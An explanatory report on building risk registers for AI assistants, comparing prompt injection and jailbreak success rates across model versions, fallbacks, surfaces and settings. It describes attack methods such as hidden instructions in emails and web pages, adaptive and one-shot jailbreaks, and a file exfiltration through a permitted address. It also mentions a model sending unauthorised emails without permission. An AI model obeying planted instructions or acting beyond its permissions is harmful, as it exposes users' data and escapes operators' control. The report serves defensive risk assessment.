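# Designing Risk Registers for AI Systems Whose Vulnerability Changes with Model Version and Context

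## What a risk register records, and what an attack success rate is

A risk register is an organisation's list of what could go wrong. Each entry describes one risk, rates how likely it is and how much harm it would do, sets out the organisation's response, and names a person responsible for it. Managers can use the register to compare different kinds of risk and decide which deserve money and attention first.

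An ordinary risk register entry has room for only one likelihood, which is a poor fit for AI systems. An attack that almost never works against one version of an AI model may work often against another, or against the same version once it has more tools and permissions.

### The standard fields

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a template for cybersecurity risk registers in its IR 8286 series, a main report and four companion volumes. The main report and two of the companions have revisions dated December 2025. The template in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) has twelve fields. The first two are an identifying number and a priority rank, and the other ten hold the main information about each risk.

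The risk description is a short statement of cause and effect. It should name a threat, the asset it strikes, how the threat reaches that asset and the consequence. Under NIST's guidance, an analyst can work with a hurricane that drives a storm surge into the data centre and damages critical file servers, but not with "I'm worried about floods". *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a criminal who exploits a software flaw in a customer website and takes confidential data, after which the company loses revenue, suffers reputational damage and faces trouble with regulators. Each entry also has a category, which lets someone group similar risks when departments combine their registers.

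Three fields record the assessment of each risk. Likelihood is the probability that the harmful event happens at least once in a stated period, such as a year. NIST recommends using the same period for every entry, since a 20% chance per year is a much higher risk than a 20% chance per decade. Impact is the harm the event would cause. The exposure rating combines likelihood and impact, usually by multiplying them.

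NIST's sample register multiplies likelihood by impact to get exposure. A ransomware attack on the financial systems has a likelihood of 0.9 and an impact of 0.9, so its exposure is about 80%, rated high. The theft of a PC from the reception area has a likelihood of 0.75 but an impact of only 0.1, so its exposure is 7.5%, rated low. The imaginary organisation spends $3.7 million on the first risk and nothing on the second.

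That decision goes into three response fields, which give the type of response, its cost and a brief description. NIST lists four types of response to harmful risks: accepting the risk, transferring part of it (by buying insurance, for example), mitigating it with controls, or avoiding it. The last two fields give the risk owner, who is accountable for the entry, and the entry's current status. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the present controls working as they actually do. The basic template has no column for it, but NIST lets organisations add one.

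Such a row is deliberately compact, and the detail belongs in a longer form, the risk detail record. The sample record from Quinn and colleagues has spaces for the system affected, the source of the threat, the conditions that make the system vulnerable, the primary and secondary harm, and the likelihood before and after controls. It also has spaces for where the information came from, when someone identified the risk, and when the follow-up is due. None of the register's own twelve fields is a date, although NIST points out that the register shows the situation at a single point in time.

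### Attacks on AI systems and how testers count them

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the system act against its user or operator. It works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The text of an incoming email reaches the model together with the company's instructions, and the model may follow those in the email instead. NIST (2025), in a separate taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. NIST calls the hidden kind "indirect" prompt injection because the attacker plants the text in an outside source and need not be a user of the system.

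A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help it was trained or configured to refuse. The attacker is normally the user, and the harm comes from what the model tells that person. In a prompt injection, the user is often the victim. The two attacks can share techniques, but they lead to different harms, so they would usually need separate entries in a register.

To measure how well a system resists either kind, testers run a set of attacks against it and count the successes. The attack success rate is the share of tested attack goals or attempts judged successful under stated conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, supply a notation that makes the conditions visible. They write a system's response as L(P; φ), where L is the system, P is the prompt it receives, and φ stands for its configuration: the standing instructions,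 the setting that controls how random its answers are, the maximum length of an answer and so on. A judge J then assigns 1 to a success and 0 to a failure. For n attacks tried once each, the rate is

attack success rate = (1/n) × [J(L(P₁; φ)) + … + J(L(Pₙ; φ))].

The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain words, or another AI model. Changing the system, configuration, set of attacks, judge or attempt budget can change the number, but people still call it the attack success rate. The attempt budget, written k, is the number of tries the attacker gets before the tester counts the result.

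A model version is a fixed set of weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, identified precisely enough that someone can repeat a test on it. A product name may not be precise enough, because a supplier can change the weights and keep the name. The deployment context is everything around the model that affects an attack: its instructions, tools, permissions, settings, safeguards and users. NIST notes in the taxonomy that building a model into an application can add risks that the model alone does not have, such as exposing the application's data.

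NIST's register guidance uses "context" differently from this report. There it covers the organisation's surroundings and habits, including its regulators, customers, culture and appetite for risk. NIST treats this context as an input to the register and does not record it there directly. An analyst could therefore follow the template and complete an entry without recording anything about how the AI system is set up.

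### An ordinary entry for an email assistant

Suppose a company's customer service team uses an AI assistant that reads incoming email, looks up customer records and can send messages. The security manager worries that hidden text in an email could make the assistant forward customer records to an outsider. An ordinary register might hold the following invented entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
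| ID | 14 |
| Priority | 6 |
| Risk description | An outside attacker hides instructions in an email to customer service. The AI assistant follows them and forwards customer records to an outside address, leading to regulatory penalties and loss of customers. |
| Risk category | Data disclosure |
| Likelihood | 2 out of 5 |
| Impact | 4 out of 5 |
| Exposure rating | 8 out of 25 |
| Response type | Mitigate |
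| Response cost | $20,000 |
| Response description | Filter incoming email; instruct the assistant to ignore commands found in messages |
| Risk owner | Head of customer service |
| Status | Open |

Entry 14 is decent by the usual standards. It describes a threat, a method, an asset and a consequence, and it has an owner and a budget for the response. Scores from 1 to 5 are a common shorthand, although NIST's own sample uses decimals and the words low, moderate and high. Such scales have faults for any hazard; an older NIST guide describes them as using numbers "whose values and meanings are not maintained in other contexts". Even if the manager replaced the 2 with a careful percentage, entry 14 would still have a problem.

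### What the row cannot answer

The entry mentions "the AI assistant" but doesn't give the model version. If the supplier moves the company to a new version next month, a reader cannot tell whether the 2 describes the old version or the new one, or whether anybody has tested either.

The description also omits permissions. It covers what the assistant might do, but not what it is able to do or who would have to approve first. It therefore fits both an assistant that can email any address, which gives an attacker a way to get records out, and one that can only draft replies for an employee to approve.

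The row also doesn't describe how persistent the attacker is. Someone who sends a single email copied from a public list is a weaker opponent than someone who sends fifty and rewrites each after seeing how the assistant responds. Testers call the first kind of attack static, because it is fixed in advance, and the second adaptive. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks testers to report limits on responses, the number of separate searches for an attack and the rules for stopping, along with the version and instructions of any model that acted as judge. A likelihood of 2 based on one try per attack may be far too low for a patient attacker.

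A test result describes the system on the day of the test, but the entry records neither that date nor any changes to the system since. It also lacks a review trigger, which is a change or observation that would require someone to reassess the entry before its next scheduled review. The status "Open" means only that the risk still exists, which the owner already knew.

A calculation can show how much these omissions matter. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, a hospital's analysts estimate a 70% chance that a criminal group will target its records and, from internal testing and network scans, a 30% chance that the attack would succeed. They multiply the two to get a likelihood of 21%. Suppose the email company also faces a 70% chance of being targeted this year, and that an attack would have a 1% chance of success against the model version it used in January and a 30% chance against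 the version that replaced it in March. These two chances of success are invented, as is the company's scale, which scores a likelihood below 5% as 1, 5% to 20% as 2, and 20% to 50% as 3.

The likelihood is 0.7% with the January version, which scores 1, and 21% with the March version, which scores 3. The recorded score of 2 looks like a reasonable compromise, but it is too high for January and too low for March. Attackers' interest in the company and the value of its customer records have not increased. If the impact stays at 4, the exposure rating should have risen from 4 to 12, but the register shows 8 throughout.

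Let T be the chance that someone attacks during the period and S the chance that the attack succeeds. The likelihood is then roughly T × S. A single score works reasonably well when S stays fairly steady between reviews, or when the owner can see the events that change it. For an AI system, S depends on the model version v, the deployment context c and the attempt budget k, so it is better written S(v, c, k). The entry gives one value of this function without the v, c and k that produced it, so a reader cannot tell when the value no longer applies.

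The likelihood of other risks also depends on conditions. NIST calls the estimation of likelihood "context-driven", and in its example, a server's likelihood of failing depends on the machine's age, its network and the reliability of its software. Ordinary software also changes version all the time, but security teams keep an inventory of what they run, and Quinn and colleagues describe automated tools that compare it with published lists of known flaws. A known flaw is usually either present in a given version or absent from it. Susceptibility to prompt injection, however, is a rate, which can differ between two installations of the same model and rise with the number of tries. The inventory needs the version number, but that number is not enough to determine S.

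Combining registers can make matters worse. *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025) describes how a manager merges similar risks from several departments into one representative entry and drops columns that the next level up does not need. The merged description must include the type of information at stake, and each entry keeps an identifier that leads back to its source. If departments have treated the same scenario differently, someone should find out why. Suppose the company's sales team also has an assistant, which runs on another model and cannot send anything without approval. Both teams hold customer records and fear hidden text in email, so a manager could merge the two entries and stay within the guidance. The identifier would lead back to two rows, neither of which explains why the risks differ.

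NIST's format allows a better entry than entry 14. Under the series, organisations can add fields, or keep the extra information elsewhere with a link to the register. The risk detail record already has lines for the system affected, the conditions that make it vulnerable and the source of the information, and a careful analyst could put the model version, the permissions and the test date there. However, no lines are labelled for these details, so a busy analyst could write only "AI assistant" and "supplier's test". Entry 14 lacks a configuration record, a part of the entry that names the exact model version and deployment context to which its ratings apply.

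## The model version as part of the risk

Entry 14's configuration record has to specify the exact model inside "the AI assistant", but suppliers' model names don't always identify a single set of weights.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a copy of a model's weights from a particular point in time, so software that requests a snapshot gets the same model every time. An alias is a label that the supplier can move from one snapshot to another. If a company's software requests an alias, the model it gets can change overnight even though nobody at the company has changed the software.

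In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered both fixed and moving model identifiers. An identifier ending in a date, such as claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219, referred to fixed weights that were identical on every cloud platform. An identifier ending in "-latest" was an alias that pointed to the newest snapshot. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Models overview*, aliases typically moved within a week of a new release, and customers were to use specific versions in live products.

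A missing date in the name no longer means that an identifier is an alias. Claude identifiers have had no date since the 4.6 generation, and Anthropic states that each of these maps to a single snapshot whose weights and configuration it does not update. So claude-sonnet-4-6 is fixed, while claude-sonnet-4-5, which has the same format, is an alias. OpenAI has an alias with a more obvious name, chat-latest. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed chat-latest at a new snapshot on November 24, 2026, and said it would keep updating the model regularly. OpenAI recommends other identifiers for products in use.

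An identifier is good enough for a risk register if the supplier has committed not to change the weights behind it, whether or not the identifier includes a date. The analyst has to check that the supplier has made this commitment, and then has only the supplier's word that nothing changes. If the company's software calls an alias, the entry should give both the alias and the snapshot it pointed to on the day of the test. The rating stops applying when the alias is pointed to a different snapshot.

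### One model under two names, and several under one

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are a good test of this definition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on testing published with the models, describes them as two configurations with "identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

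If a version is a fixed set of weights, the two products are one version in two deployment contexts. The register should still rate them separately, because customers buy a product and the two products carry different risks. Recording the weights and the safeguards on separate lines lets the analyst reuse evidence correctly. A test of the model without safeguards applies to both products, while a test of Fable 5.1's safeguards applies only to Fable 5.1. Anthropic similarly treats the two names as interchangeable in several tests that it ran without the production safeguards.

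When a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model can answer instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). This can distort test results. In one prompt injection test, the security firm Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against coding assistants, with 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. The reported success rate against Fable 5.1 was 9.26%, but Opus 4.8 had handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded, so the rate reported for Fable 5.1 is really a measurement of Opus 4.8.

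Fallbacks of this kind probably also explain why Opus 5 got two different scores on the coding test. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave the model's attack success rate as 0.56%, while the September card gives 2.68%. Between the two cards, Anthropic began including fallbacks in the test, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. Sonnet 5, another Claude model, had no fallbacks, and its rate stayed at about 0.3%.

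The email company's configuration record should therefore list every model that may answer a request, including any the company did not choose. Fallbacks may be rare for an email assistant. In a different Gray Swan test, they affected fewer than 10% of Fable 5.1's tool-use runs and about half of its coding runs. The manager still needs to know about them, because the supplier could replace the older model without changing the product's name.

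### The case for keeping the old rating

Suppose the supplier moves the company to a new version in March. The manager has some good reasons to leave the likelihood rating unchanged. Testing costs money, and the new model comes from the same developer and does the same job in much the same way. Developers also work on security between releases and have had time to defend against last year's attacks, so the new model should be safer, if anything. If all this is right, the old rating is at worst slightly too high, and keeping it is the cautious choice.

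*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three successive Claude models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, against the same attacks. The study measured jailbreaks, so its rates do not apply directly to entry 14, but they show how much a rating can change between releases from one developer.

The test set contained 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, such as cybersecurity, economic crime and child safety. Another AI model generated the attacks using two methods. In adaptive search, it tried several forms of a request, used the replies to identify the most promising ones and developed those further. In one-shot persuasion, it reworded each request once and got no feedback. It used both methods on every request against each of the three models, making 15,652 attempts per model. An automatic scorer flagged the apparent successes,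 and five AI judges, each from a different company, reviewed them. Franco counted a success only if at least four judges found the reply harmful.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Child safety requests, adaptive search | 18.6% | 10.17% | 5.49% |
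| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| One-shot persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The measured risk for Fable 5 was half that for Opus 4.8. It then tripled with Fable 5.1, which sounds like a minor update. A manager who reused the previous model's result each time would have overstated the risk for Fable 5 and understated it for Fable 5.1.

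The overall figure also doesn't show that attack success rates rose for some requests and fell for others. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the rate nearly halved for child safety requests under adaptive search but rose from 0.5% to 15.7% for criminal and economic requests under one-shot persuasion. The models also had different weak points. Attacks succeeded on 26.7% of phishing and ransomware requests with Opus 4.8 and on almost none with either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where attacks succeeded on 45.6% of requests. Fable 5 was the most robust model overall but the worst of the three on misinformation. A company with separate entries for fraud and child safety would have had to raise its fraud rating and lower its child safety rating after the release of Fable 5.1.

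### How far to trust the comparison

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two and used a newer attacker model, so part of the increase may come from a better attacker. Franco gives three reasons to doubt that this explains all of it. The two attacker models are similar in size and origin. The child safety rate fell, which a stronger attacker would not cause. The increase was also concentrated in persuasion, whereas a stronger attacker should raise the success of every type of attack by a similar amount.

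The last reason is weaker than it looks. One-shot persuasion gives the attacker no feedback for improving a poor attempt, so success depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, and a better writer could gain most there. Franco also writes that the gap between the two Fable models on adaptive search disappears once attempts without a reply are excluded, but the study's own figures are 9.74% and 12.07%. Franco concludes that the direction of the change is defensible but its size is uncertain, which seems fair. Anthropic's own test of plainly harmful requests found a much smaller change in the same direction. Without added instructions, the share of harmless responses fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

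Refusals also complicate the comparison. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of attempts. Among the attempts that drew a reply, adaptive search worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's advantage against that attack came from not replying. For a risk register, an empty reply is real protection because it does no harm, but a supplier may well reduce that protection in the next version, since customers dislike models that refuse too much. On persuasion, the differences between the models remain even among attempts that drew a reply.

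The ranking of the models also depends partly on the judges, who can make mistakes and differ in strictness. If only one or two judges have to agree, Opus 4.8 is the weakest model, with a rate of 10.39% against 9.91% for Fable 5.1 when one judge is enough. If three or more must agree, Fable 5.1 is the weakest. Fable 5 does best at every setting, and Fable 5.1's rate is between 2.2 and 5 times higher. The most important finding for someone upgrading from Fable 5, that Fable 5.1 is more vulnerable, therefore holds regardless of how strict the judging is.

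### A benchmark on which newer models did better

Recent Claude models have a more encouraging record on prompt injection, the attack in entry 14. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents, systems that can act as well as write text. It turned the results into a benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several developers. It selects attacks that worked against several models, replays them against new ones, and estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

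The first edition had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. When allowed up to 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. With a single attempt, the rates were 0.5% and 0.2%. Anthropic found larger improvements in its own test of agents that use a web browser. With the extra safeguards off and the model's extended reasoning on, the share of successful attempts fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. A company that kept its old rating after this upgrade would have overstated its risk.

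On the same benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rate of 20.8% after 15 attempts. Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model of the next generation, would have barely changed the rate, to 20.0%. Two other GPT-5.6 models would have raised it, Terra to 30.4% and Luna to 43.9%, more than double the GPT-5.5 rate.

The benchmark also has versions. The second edition, which Anthropic reported in September 2026, has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.8% for Opus 5, up from 2.0% on the first edition, and 6.5% for Fable 5, up from the 2.8% in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan had added harder or simply different material, and it now tested these models with their fallbacks on. An analyst who compared Opus 4.8's 5.5% from the first edition with Fable 5's 6.5% from the second would conclude that Fable 5 was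 more vulnerable, even though attacks on the first edition succeeded about half as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the second edition, against 6.5% for its predecessor. In Franco's jailbreak test, the same change of version tripled the success rate. The two results are compatible because they concern different attacks, but they show that "the new version is safer" is too vague to put in a register. The email company would have had reason to lower the rating of entry 14 and add a separate entry for jailbreaks.

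Replayed attacks also have limits as a test. Gray Swan used earlier Claude models to train a stronger automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then ran it on the same scenarios against later models. When the models ran without the safeguards specific to prompt injection, the attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 19.47% against Sonnet 5, an older model. Anthropic regards this test as far more generous to the attacker than real conditions, and that is surely true for an outsider who has never seen the company's system. Still, Opus 5 did much worse than Sonnet 5 on this test, although it did better on the first edition of the benchmark (2.0% against 5.9%).

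### Do old attacks stop working?

Franco also tried static disguises, such as putting a request into code, on the two older models. These succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and in 0.04% against Fable 5. A register entry based on such attacks is probably out of date.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition hosted by Gray Swan, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and also keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

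These rates come from a contest whose participants varied widely in skill and could see the conversation they were attacking, so they don't predict how often attacks would succeed against a particular company. They are useful for comparing models, and they suggest that similarly capable models can differ in how well they resist attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 have nearly the same score on a well-known test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all 13 models, the link between capability and robustness was weak and not statistically significant. CAISI, which helped to analyse the data, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help organisations choose a model.

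Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models that had taken part and two that had not. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. The 16% figure may understate Gemini 3 Pro's vulnerability, because nobody wrote the attacks with that model in mind. Anthropic excludes models that were targets in the competitions from its own comparisons for that reason.

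Anthropic found something similar with its browser test. Professional testers developed attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on later models. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 6.04% of attempts against Fable 5 and 2.64% against Fable 5.1. Of the 29 successes against Fable 5.1, 21 came after a fallback to an older model.

A single failed rerun of an old attack is weak evidence that a developer has fixed the vulnerability. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks did not work a second time even on the model they had originally beaten. If an attack works half the time on one version, a single rerun on a new version will fail half the time even if the new version is no better. Five reruns in a row would all fail only about 3% of the time, so a tester should repeat each old attack several times before concluding that it no longer works.

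### Which old attacks are worth rerunning

Attacks that beat a robust model tend to work on weaker ones, and the reverse is much less common. In the competition data, the 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The set of 44 attacks is small, and participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another, which may make transfer look more common than it is.

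*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a different method. The researchers gave agents 18 ordinary tasks on existing copies of six popular websites, including an email service. For each task, they hid 35 different instructions in the page, one at a time, for a total of 630 combinations. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked on a planted button or link. The success rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1.

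This asymmetry arises partly because DeepSeek-R1 failed on more attacks than GPT-5. All the models faced the same 630 attacks. GPT-5 failed on 80 of them and DeepSeek-R1 on 273. Both models failed on about 71, which is 89% of GPT-5's failures and 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. The totals alone do not explain an overlap this large, because only about 35 attacks would be shared if the two models' failures were unrelated. The models therefore share some weaknesses, and DeepSeek-R1 has many more.

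For a company with a limited budget, this suggests keeping the attacks that beat the most robust model it has tested and trying those first on any new version. If the old version was easy to attack, the attacks that worked on it may all fail against the new one, but that would be weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

### What an old result can still tell

The changes of version in these studies give a rough idea of how far a rate can move.

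| Change of version | Attack and test | Old rate | New rate | New rate divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | Jailbreaks, Franco | 5.76% | 2.72% | 0.47 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | Jailbreaks, Franco | 2.72% | 8.19% | 3.01 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | Prompt injection, Gray Swan second edition, 15 attempts | 6.5% | 1.0% | 0.15 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Prompt injection, Gray Swan first edition, 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | 0.36 |
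| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Prompt injection, Gray Swan first edition, 15 attempts | 20.8% | 20.0% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | Prompt injection, rerun of competition attacks | 45% | 16% | 0.36 |

The rate fell clearly in four cases, barely moved in one and tripled in one. This gives some support to the manager's belief that a new version is usually no worse, at least for prompt injection. But six comparisons involving three developers are too few to estimate how likely that is, and the version whose rate tripled was a point release. The table also averages over types of attack, which hides larger changes in individual types, such as one-shot persuasion, which became 18 times as successful between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

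An old rate can still help the manager decide how urgently to test. Suppose attacks succeeded 10% of the time against the January version. With the email company's invented 70% chance of being targeted, the likelihood is 7%, which scores 2 on the company's scale. If the March version improved as much as the best case in the table, the likelihood would fall to about 1% and the score to 1. If the success rate tripled, the likelihood would rise to 21% and the score to 3, so the manager should test before the switch. If the January success rate were 1% instead, tripling it would leave the score at 1, and the test could reasonably wait a few weeks if the assistant's permissions stay the same. Waiting would still be risky, because one-shot persuasion on criminal and economic requests became about 30 times as successful between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and a rise of that size would take the score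 from 1 to 3.

The old result is also still evidence that the scenario can happen, so the entry should stay open even if the first tests of the new version find nothing. The invented example below shows how the version lines of entry 14's configuration record might look in March.

| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | The supplier's full identifier for the March version |
| Fixed or alias | Fixed, according to the supplier's documentation on March 2 |
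| Other models that may answer | One older model, after a safety filter blocks a request |
| Version behind the present likelihood | January version |
| Status of the likelihood | Carried over; no test yet on the March version |
| Old attacks to rerun | 12 that worked in January, five attempts each |

If any of the 12 attacks works on the March version, the manager knows that the weakness remains after the upgrade. If none works, the likelihood stays labelled "carried over" until someone has tried new attacks.

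## The deployment context, and when one risk needs several entries

Entry 14's configuration record can now identify the weights behind the assistant. But the same weights may be much easier to attack in one part of the company than in another, because whoever sets up an assistant chooses what it reads, what it can do and which safeguards it has.

### Recording the context

An entry's likelihood is roughly T × S, where T is the chance that someone attacks and S is the chance that the attack succeeds. T depends heavily on who can place text before the model. Anyone can write to a customer service address, while only employees can edit an internal manual. The attacker doesn't need to single the company out, because, as Anthropic points out, one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every assistant that summarises it. An assistant that browses the web reads text from even more strangers,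 and Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible carrier of hidden instructions.

Tools and permissions determine whether the harmful event is possible. The record should list what the assistant can read, what it can change, where it can send data and which actions need a person's approval. People can easily underestimate where data can go. VentureBeat describes how the security firm PromptArmor extracted confidential files from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with folders on a user's computer. Cowork restricted which outside addresses the assistant could contact, but PromptArmor got the files out through one of the permitted addresses.

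The surface is how the model acts. In tool use, the model calls named functions, such as one that sends an email. In coding, it edits files and runs commands. It may also operate a web browser, or a whole desktop by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. The company's email assistant works through tool use.

S also depends on the operator's instructions (the standing text it gives the model), the reasoning setting and the safeguards. The effect of the instructions can vary with the surface. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky steps without permission and, in rare cases, sent unauthorised emails. Changing the instructions reduced this behaviour in coding but not on the desktop. No attacker was involved, but the result gives reason to doubt that an instruction tested on one surface will work on another.

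The reasoning setting controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Safeguards are the filters and other checks that run outside the model, and suppliers adjust these too. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, so a customer who upgraded would probably have fewer requests answered by older models as a fallback.

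The full configuration record for entry 14 might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | What to write | Entry 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier and any other models that may answer | March version; one older model after a safety block |
| Surface | How the model acts | Tool use |
| Tools and permissions | What it can read, change and send, and who approves | Reads all customer records; sends to any address without approval |
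| Operator instructions | Version number and date of the instruction file | File 7, March 2 |
| Reasoning setting | The actual value | On, medium |
| Safeguards | Each filter or check, and whether it is on | Company email filter on; supplier's injection filter on |
| Who can place text | Which people, and whether they can follow up | Anyone with the address; they can reply in the same thread |

The analyst should record whether extended reasoning was on or off, rather than writing "default", because the default can change. Gray Swan left the setting blank in tests of Claude 5 models that it labelled "without thinking", but Anthropic had changed the default, so reasoning was on. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that 0.39% of desktop attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with reasoning supposedly off. The corrected figure in September was 3.57%. Some of the increase may come from fallbacks, which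 only the September test included.

### One model on three surfaces

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 gives separate prompt injection results for coding, desktop and browser use. In the coding and desktop tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each goal and revised its attacks as it went. In the browser test, Anthropic's own attacker had 10 attempts in each of 389 scenarios. The rates below were measured with extended reasoning on, except where noted.

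| Surface | Single attempts that succeeded | Goals or scenarios with at least one success | The same, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Browser | 0.29% | 2.06% | 0.77% (reasoning off) |
| Desktop | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Multiplying the single-attempt rates by the company's invented 70% chance of being targeted gives a likelihood of 0% for coding, which scores 1, and about 12% for the desktop, which scores 2. An entry that named only the model could have either score.

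The desktop test used a different and stronger attacker, although VentureBeat attributed the contrast to moving "that same attack" from coding to the desktop. Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker because the previous desktop one never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning on. The older attacker never succeeded against Opus 4.6 under the same conditions either, so the 17.8% partly reflects the new attacker. The surfaces probably still differ somewhat. With reasoning off, the older attacker achieved 7.14% of its desktop goals within 200 attempts, while the coding attacker achieved none.

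The browser result was just as sensitive to the test. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's later results, reports a rate of 80.41% for Opus 4.6 without safeguards in a newer browser test with 148 cases. In February, the rate for the same model and surface was 2.06%.

By September 2026, attacks succeeded more often in coding than on the desktop, reversing the earlier order. Against Fable 5.1, a strengthened coding attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, while the desktop attacker succeeded in two of 2,800, or 0.07%. Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark offers a fairer comparison because it selects and replays attacks the same way for every surface. Its attack success rates for Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts were 4.1% on the desktop, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The scenarios still differ between surfaces, but these results are decent evidence that a desktop gives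 attackers more opportunities.

The email company should therefore treat a rate from another surface as a reason to test its own surface. It may have little other evidence. When VentureBeat compared the documents that developers had published by February 2026, only Anthropic's gave rates by surface. OpenAI had published benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google had described improvements in Gemini 3 over earlier models.

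### Conversations and the reasoning setting

In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 closed models under two conditions. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 harmful or manipulative prompts and gave one reply to each. In the multi-turn test, which had 6,986 attacks in total (about 466 per model), the attacker could change approach during a conversation. Both tests ran the models without the instructions and filters that a finished product would add.

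| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |

The models rank differently in the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models, although one prompt in three succeeded against it in the single-turn test. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest single-turn rates, but its multi-turn rate was nine times as high. For eight of the models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

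Extra turns can't explain all of this. All three Nova models had lower multi-turn rates, but an attacker with several turns could always open with the single-turn prompt, so a longer conversation should not make attacks less successful. The two sets of attacks probably also differ in difficulty. Conley and Chang deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the rates measure how the models behave on those prompts, not how often ordinary users cause harm.

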